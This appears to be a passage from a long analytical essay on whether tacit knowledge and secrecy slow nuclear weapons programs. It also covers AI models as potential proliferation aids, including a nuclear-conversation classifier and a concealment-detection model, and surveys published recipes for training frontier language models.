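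MacKenzie and Spinardi start from the premise that designing and building a nuclear weapon takes judgment and skill that nobody has fully written down. People acquire such skill by practice or from someone who already has it, so it decays without use and disappears if its last holders die without training anyone. Surviving documents would not contain enough for a newcomer to copy the weapon. If every country stopped designing and testing for about two generations, anyone who wanted the bomb again would therefore have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why this should be easier than inventing it the first time.

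The argument works only if the missing skill is hard to rediscover as well as necessary. If any competent engineer would rediscover it in a month, lacking it would hardly delay a country's first bomb.

### From 43 people to 3,000

In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men, and perhaps three younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plans for Los Alamos, with room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the growth partly to a decision to purify plutonium at the laboratory, but mainly to practical jobs that had looked simple but proved difficult.

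Oppenheimer's guess looks less foolish given that three people in the Livermore experiment did finish a design on paper. He and Manley had mostly overlooked the work of building an actual device from a design, which the experiment also left out.

The growth in staff doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. Los Alamos may have needed only written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi think tacit knowledge was needed, but they admit that historians had not examined the record with this question in mind. The clearest sign of tacit knowledge in their account is the influence of Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion. The physicists' early work on implosion was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple, intuitive ideas that gave them a physical understanding reportedly came from conversations with him.

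### What the designers said

Between 1989 and 1991 MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, almost all of them from Los Alamos and Livermore. Neither researcher had a security clearance, and they asked about the process of designing weapons rather than the features of any particular one. They began with well-known figures and found others through them, so senior people are overrepresented.

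The designers interviewed regarded their computer programs as approximations that a designer has to know when to trust. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests were done to investigate the physics and check the programs, not to try out a weapon. The designers used the word "judgment" for the skill that made up for the programs' limits. By their estimates, a new designer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and about ten to train fully, and the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

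They also described judgment as something a group exercises, with senior designers reviewing the work of junior ones. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their proposals. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had no such reviewers until they had finished.

One interviewee, whom MacKenzie and Spinardi identify in their notes as Art Hudgins of Livermore, had tried to put designers' knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". He also gave them the ten-year figure. He is almost certainly the A. J. Hudgins who wrote the ground rules of the Nth Country Experiment. If so, he helped to test whether novices could design a bomb from the library, but believed that nobody could learn professional design from a book. He could consistently have believed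 that the novices would succeed, since the professionals' warheads were far more advanced than the physicists' bomb.

Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in saying that only testing could teach their skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough.

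A stronger objection is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on small, sophisticated warheads, in which a slight change could ruin the result. One of them said that much of the physics is "quite forgiving", and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the role of judgment is more disputable in larger, simpler weapons. A country designing its first bomb would probably choose a simple one, so the interviews are much weaker evidence about an Nth country than about Livermore.

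MacKenzie and Spinardi do not mention the Nth Country Experiment. They probably knew little or nothing about it, because the government first released part of the summary report in the year their article appeared, and their interviewees could discuss only unclassified matters. They come closest when they remark that students at Princeton and MIT, and scientists waiting for clearance at the weapons laboratories, had drafted bomb designs from unclassified documents. The story about the scientists comes from a 1991 book on Israel's bomb by the journalist Seymour Hersh and may be a garbled account of the experiment. They use these cases to show how much was already public, then ask whether it would be enough to build a weapon.

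### Programs that started with someone else's plans

The Soviet and British programs both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb but had to repeat much of the work. Khariton was asked why he needed 70 people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work. In 1944 British planners imagined a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 more than 1,000 non-industrial staff were working on the weapon alone.

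Missing skill explains only part of this repetition. The British had left their written records at Los Alamos, so they had to redo some experiments to recover numbers they could have read in a document. Soviet leaders had reason to distrust stolen papers and would have wanted to check them in any case.

Comparing how long the programs took does not settle the question either. If personal contact with experienced people mattered most, Britain should have had a large advantage, since its team included veterans of Los Alamos. But by MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, Britain took five years, the Soviet Union took four with only documents, and France took five with neither documents nor veterans. They concede that nobody can say how long design alone would have taken, because all three countries were also waiting for fissile material.

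A better test would involve people who had both the material and the documents but not the experience. Livermore came close to this. The government founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had produced. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no successful test until March 1955. Dennis takes this as strong evidence for tacit knowledge. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying an unfamiliar material, so its failures may show only that new designs are risky, even for people who have the records of the old ones.

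MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that, as far as they could tell in 1995, every foreign program's first test had worked, which is surprising if only experienced people have the necessary skill. North Korea's disappointing first test in 2006 was an exception.

Experts disagree about how much the Chinese design helped Pakistan. Dennis, relying on news reports, thinks it had minimal effect on the speed of Pakistan's program because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the device. Kroenig reported the opposite view, that Pakistan would have had great difficulty without the design. Both could be partly right, because if enrichment was the slowest step, the design would have saved little time overall, however much work it spared the designers.

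Iraq could not make up for missing skill by buying equipment. MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books in 1997, described a program with up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers that had searched the available literature and found Western companies willing to sell it hardware. Its staff could not learn to use the imported equipment quickly enough. By 1991 its designers had produced at least five designs, and an American weapons designer judged all of them primitive but each better than the one before. They had not settled on a final, practical version. This contrasts usefully with the Livermore experiment, though Iraq probably wanted a bomb small enough for a missile, which is a harder task, and its designers had no supply of enriched uranium ready to use. Hymans and Kampani would also blame bad management and weak industry, which are difficult to separate from a shortage of skill.

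### The experiment as a counterexample

No one taught the three Livermore physicists weapon design, yet Livermore judged that they had succeeded. A capable team can therefore produce a first fission design on paper without an apprenticeship.

The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, who never claimed that a newcomer must have a teacher. A newcomer can also re-create a skill through practice, roughly as the physicists did by working through their 1966 calculations and learning which questions to ask.

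But the Nth Country physicists took only about three person-years to re-create the skill, partly because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare them to a child who has seen older siblings ride bicycles and so doesn't give up after the first few falls. The physicists had also learned how to do research from their supervisors, which is tacit knowledge too. Many countries have people with that kind of training, so it is unlikely to hold up a weapons program.

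The overconfidence that Eby and Germain criticized suggests that the physicists still lacked what the designers called judgment. Experienced designers know which predictions to doubt because they have seen predictions fail.

The experiment's success also fits the view Frank recalled, that understanding is harder to pass on than blueprints, because the physicists had no blueprints and had to develop their own understanding. A country with a stolen design has the blueprints but may lack the understanding, so if its workshops can't make a part as drawn, its engineers may not know which changes are safe. Three physicists who had worked out their own design might therefore be more useful to a government than a better design by strangers.

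### When practice stops

The United States has twice stopped testing nuclear weapons for years, which provides some evidence about what happens when designers can't practice. The first pause, a voluntary moratorium, began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Older interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during the pause people began to believe their calculations, and that young staff "really believe them if the old timers have left". A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons.

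The second pause began in the fall of 1992. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002), an anthropological study of Los Alamos, describes the work it interrupted. Designing, building and testing an experimental device took between six months and five years, and the laboratory always had several such projects under way. Newcomers learned by working on them, while senior staff confirmed and extended their own knowledge. In McNamara's account, that knowledge depended on a community that regularly worked on a shared task, so the laboratory could keep all its experts and still lose its means of producing new ones. In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a program of computer simulation, smaller experiments and old test data to replace testing, but the laboratory still had to certify the weapons every year.

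Some of the designers worried about certifying weapons without testing them. When Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired members in 1993, one said there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own. The participants also discussed whether the country should consider giving up its ability to design weapons if it could not test them. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no record that anyone objected.

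MacKenzie thought production skills were at risk too. He wrote in the London Review of Books that blueprints would become harder to use over time, because some components are very sensitive to how they are made and factories change their processes in ways that are hard to document.

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in some American warheads. The government needed more of it in the 2000s to refurbish a submarine warhead, but congressional auditors reported in 2009 that it had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Engineers made it again, but they first had to work out that the old process had depended on something whose importance the original workers had not recognized. Better records might not have helped, because the workers did not know to write this down or teach it.

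Fogbank shows that a country can lose a skill and then recover it with money, engineers and a working industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that uninvention has limits, since everyone would still know the bomb was possible, and civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work would keep some of the relevant skills alive. They also could not rule out that a country might build a crude weapon with much less effort than past programs. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that building one would be fairly easy for someone who had the material. In 1987 he co-authored a more cautious analysis, which stressed that the builders would need hands-on experience in several fields.

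### Should governments watch who trains where?

If skill travels with people, a government that wants to slow the spread of the bomb could watch where people go. After the Cold War, the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so they would not sell their expertise. Carrigan notes that the feared exodus to hostile states never happened, and that the governments worried about scientists leaving Russia paid little attention to foreigners coming in to train. She recommends treating the spread of expertise as seriously as the spread of materials, and extending export controls to knowledge with both civilian and military uses. She also recommends that governments tell the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, who is going where to work or study.

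Carrigan's main example of tacit knowledge is the small mistake that destroyed many of Iran's early centrifuges. Technicians assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat they left unbalanced the machines.

Ahmad Shariati, a physicist at Alzahra University in Tehran, used the example to argue against her. Shariati (2008), *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, observed that she had made the need for gloves explicit knowledge by publishing it. Anyone who wanted to stop the spread of tacit knowledge would therefore also have to control books, journals and conferences, which he thought would divide humanity into those with permission to know and those without. He also argued that such control would fail because people produce knowledge as well as receive it, and nobody had told the Iranians about the gloves.

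Shariati's first objection is to censorship, which Carrigan did not propose and might reject. His second is stronger, because by her own estimate the mistake probably cost Iran weeks of work, a short time for a program that had already lasted many years. Dennis accepts that a determined country will learn what it needs, and calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He thinks the delay is still worth having because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

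Shariati would rather reduce the regional tension that makes countries want a bomb, because he expects that a country will almost certainly gain the necessary knowledge eventually as science spreads. In his model, easier study abroad raises the probability that a country has that knowledge by a given date, and regional tension raises the probability that it has a weapon by then.

Some invented numbers show when he is right. Suppose *K* is 0.9 and a country with the knowledge has a 20 percent chance of getting the bomb, so *H* is 0.18. Restrictions on training that lower *K* to 0.8 reduce *H* only to 0.16, while a peace settlement that halves the 20 percent chance reduces *H* to 0.09. But if *K* were 0.2, lowering it to 0.1 would halve *H*, as the peace settlement would. Watching who trains where is therefore most useful when a country still knows little, and least useful with a country like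 Iran. Shariati also writes that every nation with enough motivation has succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with Iraq's long and expensive failure.

### Design, production and integration

The evidence that a program needs tacit knowledge is weakest for designing a first, simple fission weapon, because the Livermore physicists designed one without access to anyone else's tacit knowledge. The evidence is stronger for advanced warheads, but it comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer.

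The evidence is stronger still for production, and more of it comes from records of actual work. In 1987 three Livermore officials told Congress that documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that a factory could replicate a weapon, and that plant workers learned to bridge the gaps. In the late 1980s Livermore designers received 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon, asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb, but in 1948 they still had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of the engineering. The Livermore officials had a political reason to stress such difficulties because they were arguing against a test ban, but the Soviet and British engineers did not.

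Integration, making all the parts work together as one device, is harder to assess because historians seldom separate it from production. Carson Mark, a retired Los Alamos physicist, recalled that the people who designed the early bombs' components almost had to be present when others assembled them, because nobody else understood how they worked. The British spent their last year before the test solving problems of design, casting, assembly and plutonium supply at once. Integration probably depends on experience at least as much as production does, since someone has to know how a change in one part will affect the rest.

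In the bottleneck formula, these skills affect the time for material and the time for assembly more than the time for a first design.

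## When does access to design knowledge make a difference?

A finished design is most useful to a builder who already has the fissile material. Most of the bomb programs described so far were still waiting for theirs, so they are a poor guide to how much a design would help a builder who had it.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, estimated in a 1977 study of proliferation that a country with a modest scientific base could produce a reliable fission weapon about two years after starting a program. The country would need more than a dozen very competent people and a few tens of millions of dollars. These estimates excluded the time and money needed to get the fissile material. The office also warned that a country that had secretly prepared a weapon in advance, and then seized a civilian reprocessing plant or its plutonium, could have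 explosives within days.

The advance work would include making and testing parts as well as designing the weapon, so design accounts for only some of the two years. Still, doing all this work in advance could cut the time in which other governments know what is happening and can act from about two years to almost nothing.

### A small group with stolen material

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, thinks that making highly enriched uranium or plutonium is beyond any plausible terrorist group. In testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said that about 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's work and money went into making the material, which matches the project's accounts. A group that stole the material would avoid that work and expense, and most of what remained would be designing and building the bomb.

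The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1977 that a small group with no access to secret literature could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive if it had the material. It added that the group probably couldn't predict the yield accurately and that the device might fail completely. Ten years later, five former weapons scientists, led by J. Carson Mark and including Theodore Taylor, reached a similar but more guarded conclusion. They thought newcomers could build a crude device if they met several requirements, including long preparation and a team with skills that hijackers don't usually have. They ruled out a small, sophisticated weapon unless a state supported the work.

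Later opinions are similar. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, called a nuclear attack perhaps one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but saw little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with enough material would fail. In a 2003 interview that the National Security Archive quotes, Selden said it was "certainly possible" for a technically savvy group with a lot of resources.

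These are expert judgments, and the experts who had worked on weapons could not publish all their reasons. The Nth Country Experiment supports these judgments less than it seems to, because the physicists had Livermore's staff to do calculations and could assume that any part could be made. But the physicists also had a harder task, because Livermore wanted a design that experts would trust, while a terrorist group might accept a bomb with an unknown yield and a fair chance of failing. The reviewers' complaint that the physicists were too sure of their yield would matter much less to such a group.

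No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material to try building a nuclear weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, bought a sheep station in Australia in 1993 and looked for uranium there. It made no progress toward a nuclear weapon and used nerve gas instead. Leventhal and Hoenig (1987) reported in *Hidden Danger* that an international task force considered the probability of nuclear terrorism low but rising. The task force's reasons included the growing skill of terrorist groups and civil trade in weapon-usable plutonium and uranium.

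Thieves would also have less time than a government, because the police would be looking for them. If, to use invented numbers, the police had a 10 percent chance of finding the group in any month, a group that needed a year to build its bomb would escape discovery 28 percent of the time, and one that needed three months would escape 73 percent. Design secrecy could therefore be more useful against thieves than against most governments. But it would give the police no extra time if the group had done its design work before the theft, so guarding the material is the more dependable protection.

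### Thermonuclear weapons

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion. Every country that has tested one already had fission bombs and the plants to supply them, so it was more likely to be held back by a missing idea. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden trusted their fission design without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

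| Country | First fission explosion | First full thermonuclear explosion | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

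The Soviet date leaves out a bomb tested in 1953 that got only part of its energy from fusion and could not be scaled up in the same way.

The American hydrogen bomb program comes closest to a clear case of a program held back by a missing design. Edward Teller had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but calculations in 1950 showed that his approach would probably fail. He and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one in early 1951, and the United States tested a device about 20 months later. The missing design doesn't explain the whole delay, however, because President Truman didn't make the hydrogen bomb a priority until 1950.

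France is harder to interpret because, by later French accounts, its designers didn't have the basic concept of a thermonuclear weapon until 1967, the same year its enrichment plant began producing highly enriched uranium. China went from a fission test to a thermonuclear one fastest, partly because its physicists had started on thermonuclear theory several years before their first fission test.

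If the physicists were right about testing, even a country that was given the idea would have to test its weapon to be sure it worked, and seismic stations would probably detect the explosion. India said it had tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, but many outside experts, and later one of the program's own senior scientists, doubted that it had worked as designed. India has not held another test since then that could settle the question.

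### What did secrecy achieve?

Some American officials doubted from the start that secrecy would last. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a plan for international control, written largely by David Lilienthal's board, which included Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal report treated the American lead as temporary. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous activities, such as uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production, and leave safer work to individual countries. If a government seized a plant, other countries would see it and have time to respond before that government had a bomb. The plan would in effect have controlled the longest step in the bottleneck formula. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and Congress passed the secrecy law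 instead.

Secrecy did not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. In a study released by the Nautilus Institute (2012), Donald O'Shei writes that Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China all became nuclear powers despite extraordinary American measures. He thought there were enough sophisticated minds around the world that other countries would eventually succeed.

But secrecy could have delayed these countries without stopping them. The delay was probably small in most of the early programs, since they were waiting for fissile material anyway.

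The United States was also less secretive about producing fissile material, usually the slower step, than about weapon design, which was protected by law. In 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a program to share civilian nuclear technology under safeguards, and at a 1955 conference in Geneva several governments published a great deal about reactors and reprocessing. Governments had good reason to publish, because they wanted nuclear electricity, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1977 that experience with power reactors had significantly lowered the technical barriers to weapons. The most damaging later leak, Khan's, was mainly about enrichment, another way to produce fissile material.

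The most famous test of design secrecy concerned the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how he thought the weapon worked. He had used unclassified literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked its publication. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one at home.

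The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing similar information. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. By going to court, the government had also shown that it considered Morland's account worth suppressing, which readers could not have known from the article alone.

Publication led to no visible rush of new thermonuclear powers. Since 1979 only India and North Korea have announced a first thermonuclear test, 19 and 38 years after the article. This is weak evidence that the secret was worthless, because very few countries had the fission weapons needed to use it. For the same reason, only a few countries could have been a danger, but Warren's concern about speed was reasonable for them.

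Wellerstein's 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*, describes a system that scientists and officials kept arguing over and rebuilding, with different aims in different decades. These aims included keeping the Soviet Union behind, limiting public controversy and, later, slowing proliferation. A secret that failed at one might still have served another, so it is difficult to give a single verdict on the policy.

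Although the National Security Archive has an interest in openness, it wrote in 2025 that design information "deserves special protection", while calling access to fissile material the most significant barrier. Both views are reasonable, because a government can release a secret later but cannot take back a publication. Design secrecy also matters most after the other barriers have failed, when someone has stolen material or a country has enriched uranium without inspectors finding it. Cheap centrifuges could make such hidden enrichment more common.

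The argument for secrecy is stronger for detailed designs than for general principles, which have been public for decades. But secrecy means the public must take officials' word for how dangerous the protected information is. Livermore's assessment of the Nth Country design, for example, is unpublished.

### AI models as a new source of help

The Livermore physicists had a library but no experienced colleague to consult. A capable AI model could in principle partly fill that role by explaining calculations, suggesting the next question and pointing out errors. It could do the same for an engineer building a centrifuge, which might matter more.

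A company can't easily find out how much its model would help, since the correct answers are secret. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear arsenal, whose staff tested Claude in a secure environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a presidential memorandum that October also called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings. Anthropic does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations, according to the system card, or safety document, it released with its Claude 4 models in May 2025.

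In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or harmless. Anthropic built it from an NNSA list of warning signs that could be shared outside the classified system. They tested it on invented conversations (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), partly to protect users' privacy.

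The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning examples and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. For these figures to be consistent, about 73 percent of the examples must have been concerning. If there were 300 in all, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless examples in the long run could still flag none of those 80.

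This matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million conversations are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would catch about 95 of the concerning ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic found such mistakes when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. After news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

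*NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) describes the classifier as a tool for determining whether AI is providing knowledge that people could misuse. Anthropic's published tests measured only how well the classifier sorts conversations. A good score doesn't show how much a model could help a weapons program, or whether it would help with design or production. Production questions are probably harder for any such filter to classify, because a question about enrichment or reprocessing can look just like civilian engineering.

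More public measurement may not come soon. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a joint effort by leading AI companies, says it will release material only after expert review, because publications could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. The companies face the same trade-off between safety and public scrutiny as the Energy Department does with the Livermore reports.

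### A model of concealment and detection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) use a mathematical model to ask whether technology will help governments hide a bomb program faster than it helps others find one. They consider both design and production, and think AI models may guide less experienced people through building a weapon and may also advise on centrifuges, reactors and reprocessing. Building the weapon particularly worries them because it can happen in small laboratories, while inspectors mostly watch for the production of material.

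The model gives the hiders a score *P* and the detectors a score *D*, and calls *P* − *D* the Relative Advantage Index. *P* starts at 20, grows quickly at first, then levels off toward 120. *D* starts at 50 and rises in occasional jumps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. Countries start secret programs at an average rate of one every 20 years, and the chance of catching each depends on the index. The model then adds up the attempts expected to escape detection over ten years.

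The results below use Allison and Herzog's three speeds for *P*, which they call Limited, Disruptive and Transformative AI. The crossover, when *P* overtakes *D*, follows from their equations.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time of *P* | Crossover | Undetected attempts in 10 years | With much better detection | With more attempts as hiding gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3 years | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
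| Disruptive | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

The last two columns each change one thing about the basic scenario. If the expected number of undetected attempts is 1.44, the chance of at least one is 76 percent.

The chance of detection falls steeply around the crossover. Detectors catch nearly every program before it, but soon afterward they catch only about one in ten. The fourth column is therefore close to 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years left after the crossover. That gives 0.045 × 3.7, or 0.17, for Limited AI and 0.045 × 8.9, or 0.40, for Transformative AI.

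Better detection barely helps when AI improves fastest. The extra investment delays the crossover by only about four months, and the hiders always win in the end because even the improved detectors reach a score of just 82, well below the hiders' ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI improves very rapidly, controlling the technology or reducing countries' reasons to want a bomb would achieve more than detection. That conclusion follows from scores they chose, which nobody has measured.

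They acknowledge this, and call the index a way to structure analysis, not a forecast. The attempt rate has some support from history. Between 1991 and 2024, inspectors and governments uncovered two secret programs that had begun in 1991 or later, or about 0.06 a year, though this count can't include programs that nobody found. The growth rates are based on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing and on general progress in computing and AI, not on tests of how much an AI model helps with nuclear work.

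The main dispute is whether general progress of that kind would transfer to nuclear programs. Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, expects governments to keep struggling to use new technologies in these programs because the work is complex, depends on tacit knowledge and needs strong institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because people everywhere already use it. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobby racers became the core of the military's drone force. Iraq's trouble with its imported equipment suggests that this comparison is more convincing for calculation and planning than for running a plant.

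The model also combines help with design and help with production in a single score, *P*, although their effects would differ greatly between countries. Better design help would do little for a country without material, such as Libya, but could save a good deal of time for one with a hidden stock of enriched uranium.

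## What has been published about training a frontier AI model?

The Livermore physicists had to learn bomb design from general science because governments kept the designs secret. People who train AI models have published far more about their methods. Some have released every setting of a training run, along with the data and code.

The frontier models discussed here are large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Each contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. A training recipe describes how the developers did this, whether or not they publish it.

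Fully open projects release the weights, the training data, the code and the logs of the training runs. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, released all of these for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists every dataset it used so that anyone can download them, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained on AMD's chips. Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, release the finished weights and publish long technical reports, but usually don't release the training data. Closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models and keep the weights private. Their reports mostly cover the models' abilities and safety.

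A project can be open about one stage and not another. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research assistant whose makers published how they trained it. They started from someone else's open-weight model, whose original data and recipe are not fully available, so DR Tulu doesn't count as fully open.

The most complete published training recipes generally describe models some way below the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, came closest to an exception. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, it ranked fourth of 580 models on a widely used index of test scores, and Moonshot published a 47-page report on it.

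### Architecture

The architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside the model. Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Most of the largest models use a "mixture of experts", in which a layer has hundreds of feed-forward networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, on any one token.

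*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of layers (61), the number of experts in each (384, plus one that every token uses) and the equations for the new parts. Releasing the weights would reveal much of this anyway, because nobody can run them without knowing how they fit together. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot did not disclose how many parameters Kimi K3 used per token when it announced the model. It released the weights ten days later, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the layout of the model's 93 layers from its configuration file.

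Closed developers can keep their architectures secret because they don't release the weights. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

### Data

Developers collect text, mostly from the web, and remove duplicates and junk. They also try to remove the questions they will later use to test the model. Then they decide how much of each kind of text to include. Many now add synthetic data, which is text that existing models have written for use in training.

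The fullest recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. (Its models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) The university released six models, with 21.6 terabytes of training data and the programs that produced it. The university trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the project's tokens were synthetic.

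*DeepSeek-V4* gives much less detail about data than about architecture. It reports a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and names the main categories, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but not the share of each. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also lists categories and gives a total, 30 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models.

A newcomer can't easily guess the missing shares of the training mixture. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide by a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives the example of scientific papers. Adding many of them doesn't produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though they look like excellent training material, because they are so specialized and their style is so narrow. The company had already published the exact mixture for its own small model in *SmolLM3*.

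The web pages used for training are open to anyone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that most of the data needed for frontier models is public, but the most expensive kind, which experts label by hand, usually belongs to the companies that paid for it.

### Pretraining

Pretraining takes most of the computing power. At each step, the computers take a batch of text, measure how well the model predicts each token, and adjust the weights slightly. The measure is called the loss:

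loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The largest K2-Horizon model had an average loss of 0.88 near the end of its first phase of pretraining, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent.

The recipe for this stage is mainly a list of settings. The batch size sets how much text the model sees between adjustments, and the learning rate sets how large each adjustment is. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps of 33.6 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. DeepSeek publishes the same kind of detail. Its learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps, stays at its peak for most of the run, and falls to a tenth of the peak at the end.

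Both teams trained on short passages first and then on longer ones. The K2-Horizon team did much of this in a separate stage called mid-training, which used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and lengthened the passages from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

Good open-weight reports therefore disclose most of the settings for pretraining. Closed developers disclose almost none.

### Reinforcement learning and other later stages

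A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish long tasks. Developers first train it to imitate good examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each task needs an environment, which is a place to work and a way to score the result. For a programming task, this might be a copy of software with a known bug and tests that pass only when the model has fixed the bug.

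*MiMo-V2.6* gives unusually concrete figures for reinforcement learning. At each step, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, producing about 25,000 attempts and around three billion tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, of which about 44 percent went to generating attempts, 44 percent to updating the model, and 13 percent to grading.

Several developers now train specialist models and then combine them. DeepSeek trained separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by outsiders on Moonshot's report, Moonshot did much the same with nine specialists, which differed in subject and reasoning effort. The K2-Horizon team merged the weights of its five specialists directly, which took a few minutes.

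The methods are public in outline, and often as equations. The training environments are harder to get. Xiaomi released a curated set along with its reinforcement learning software, but such releases are still uncommon.

### Evaluation

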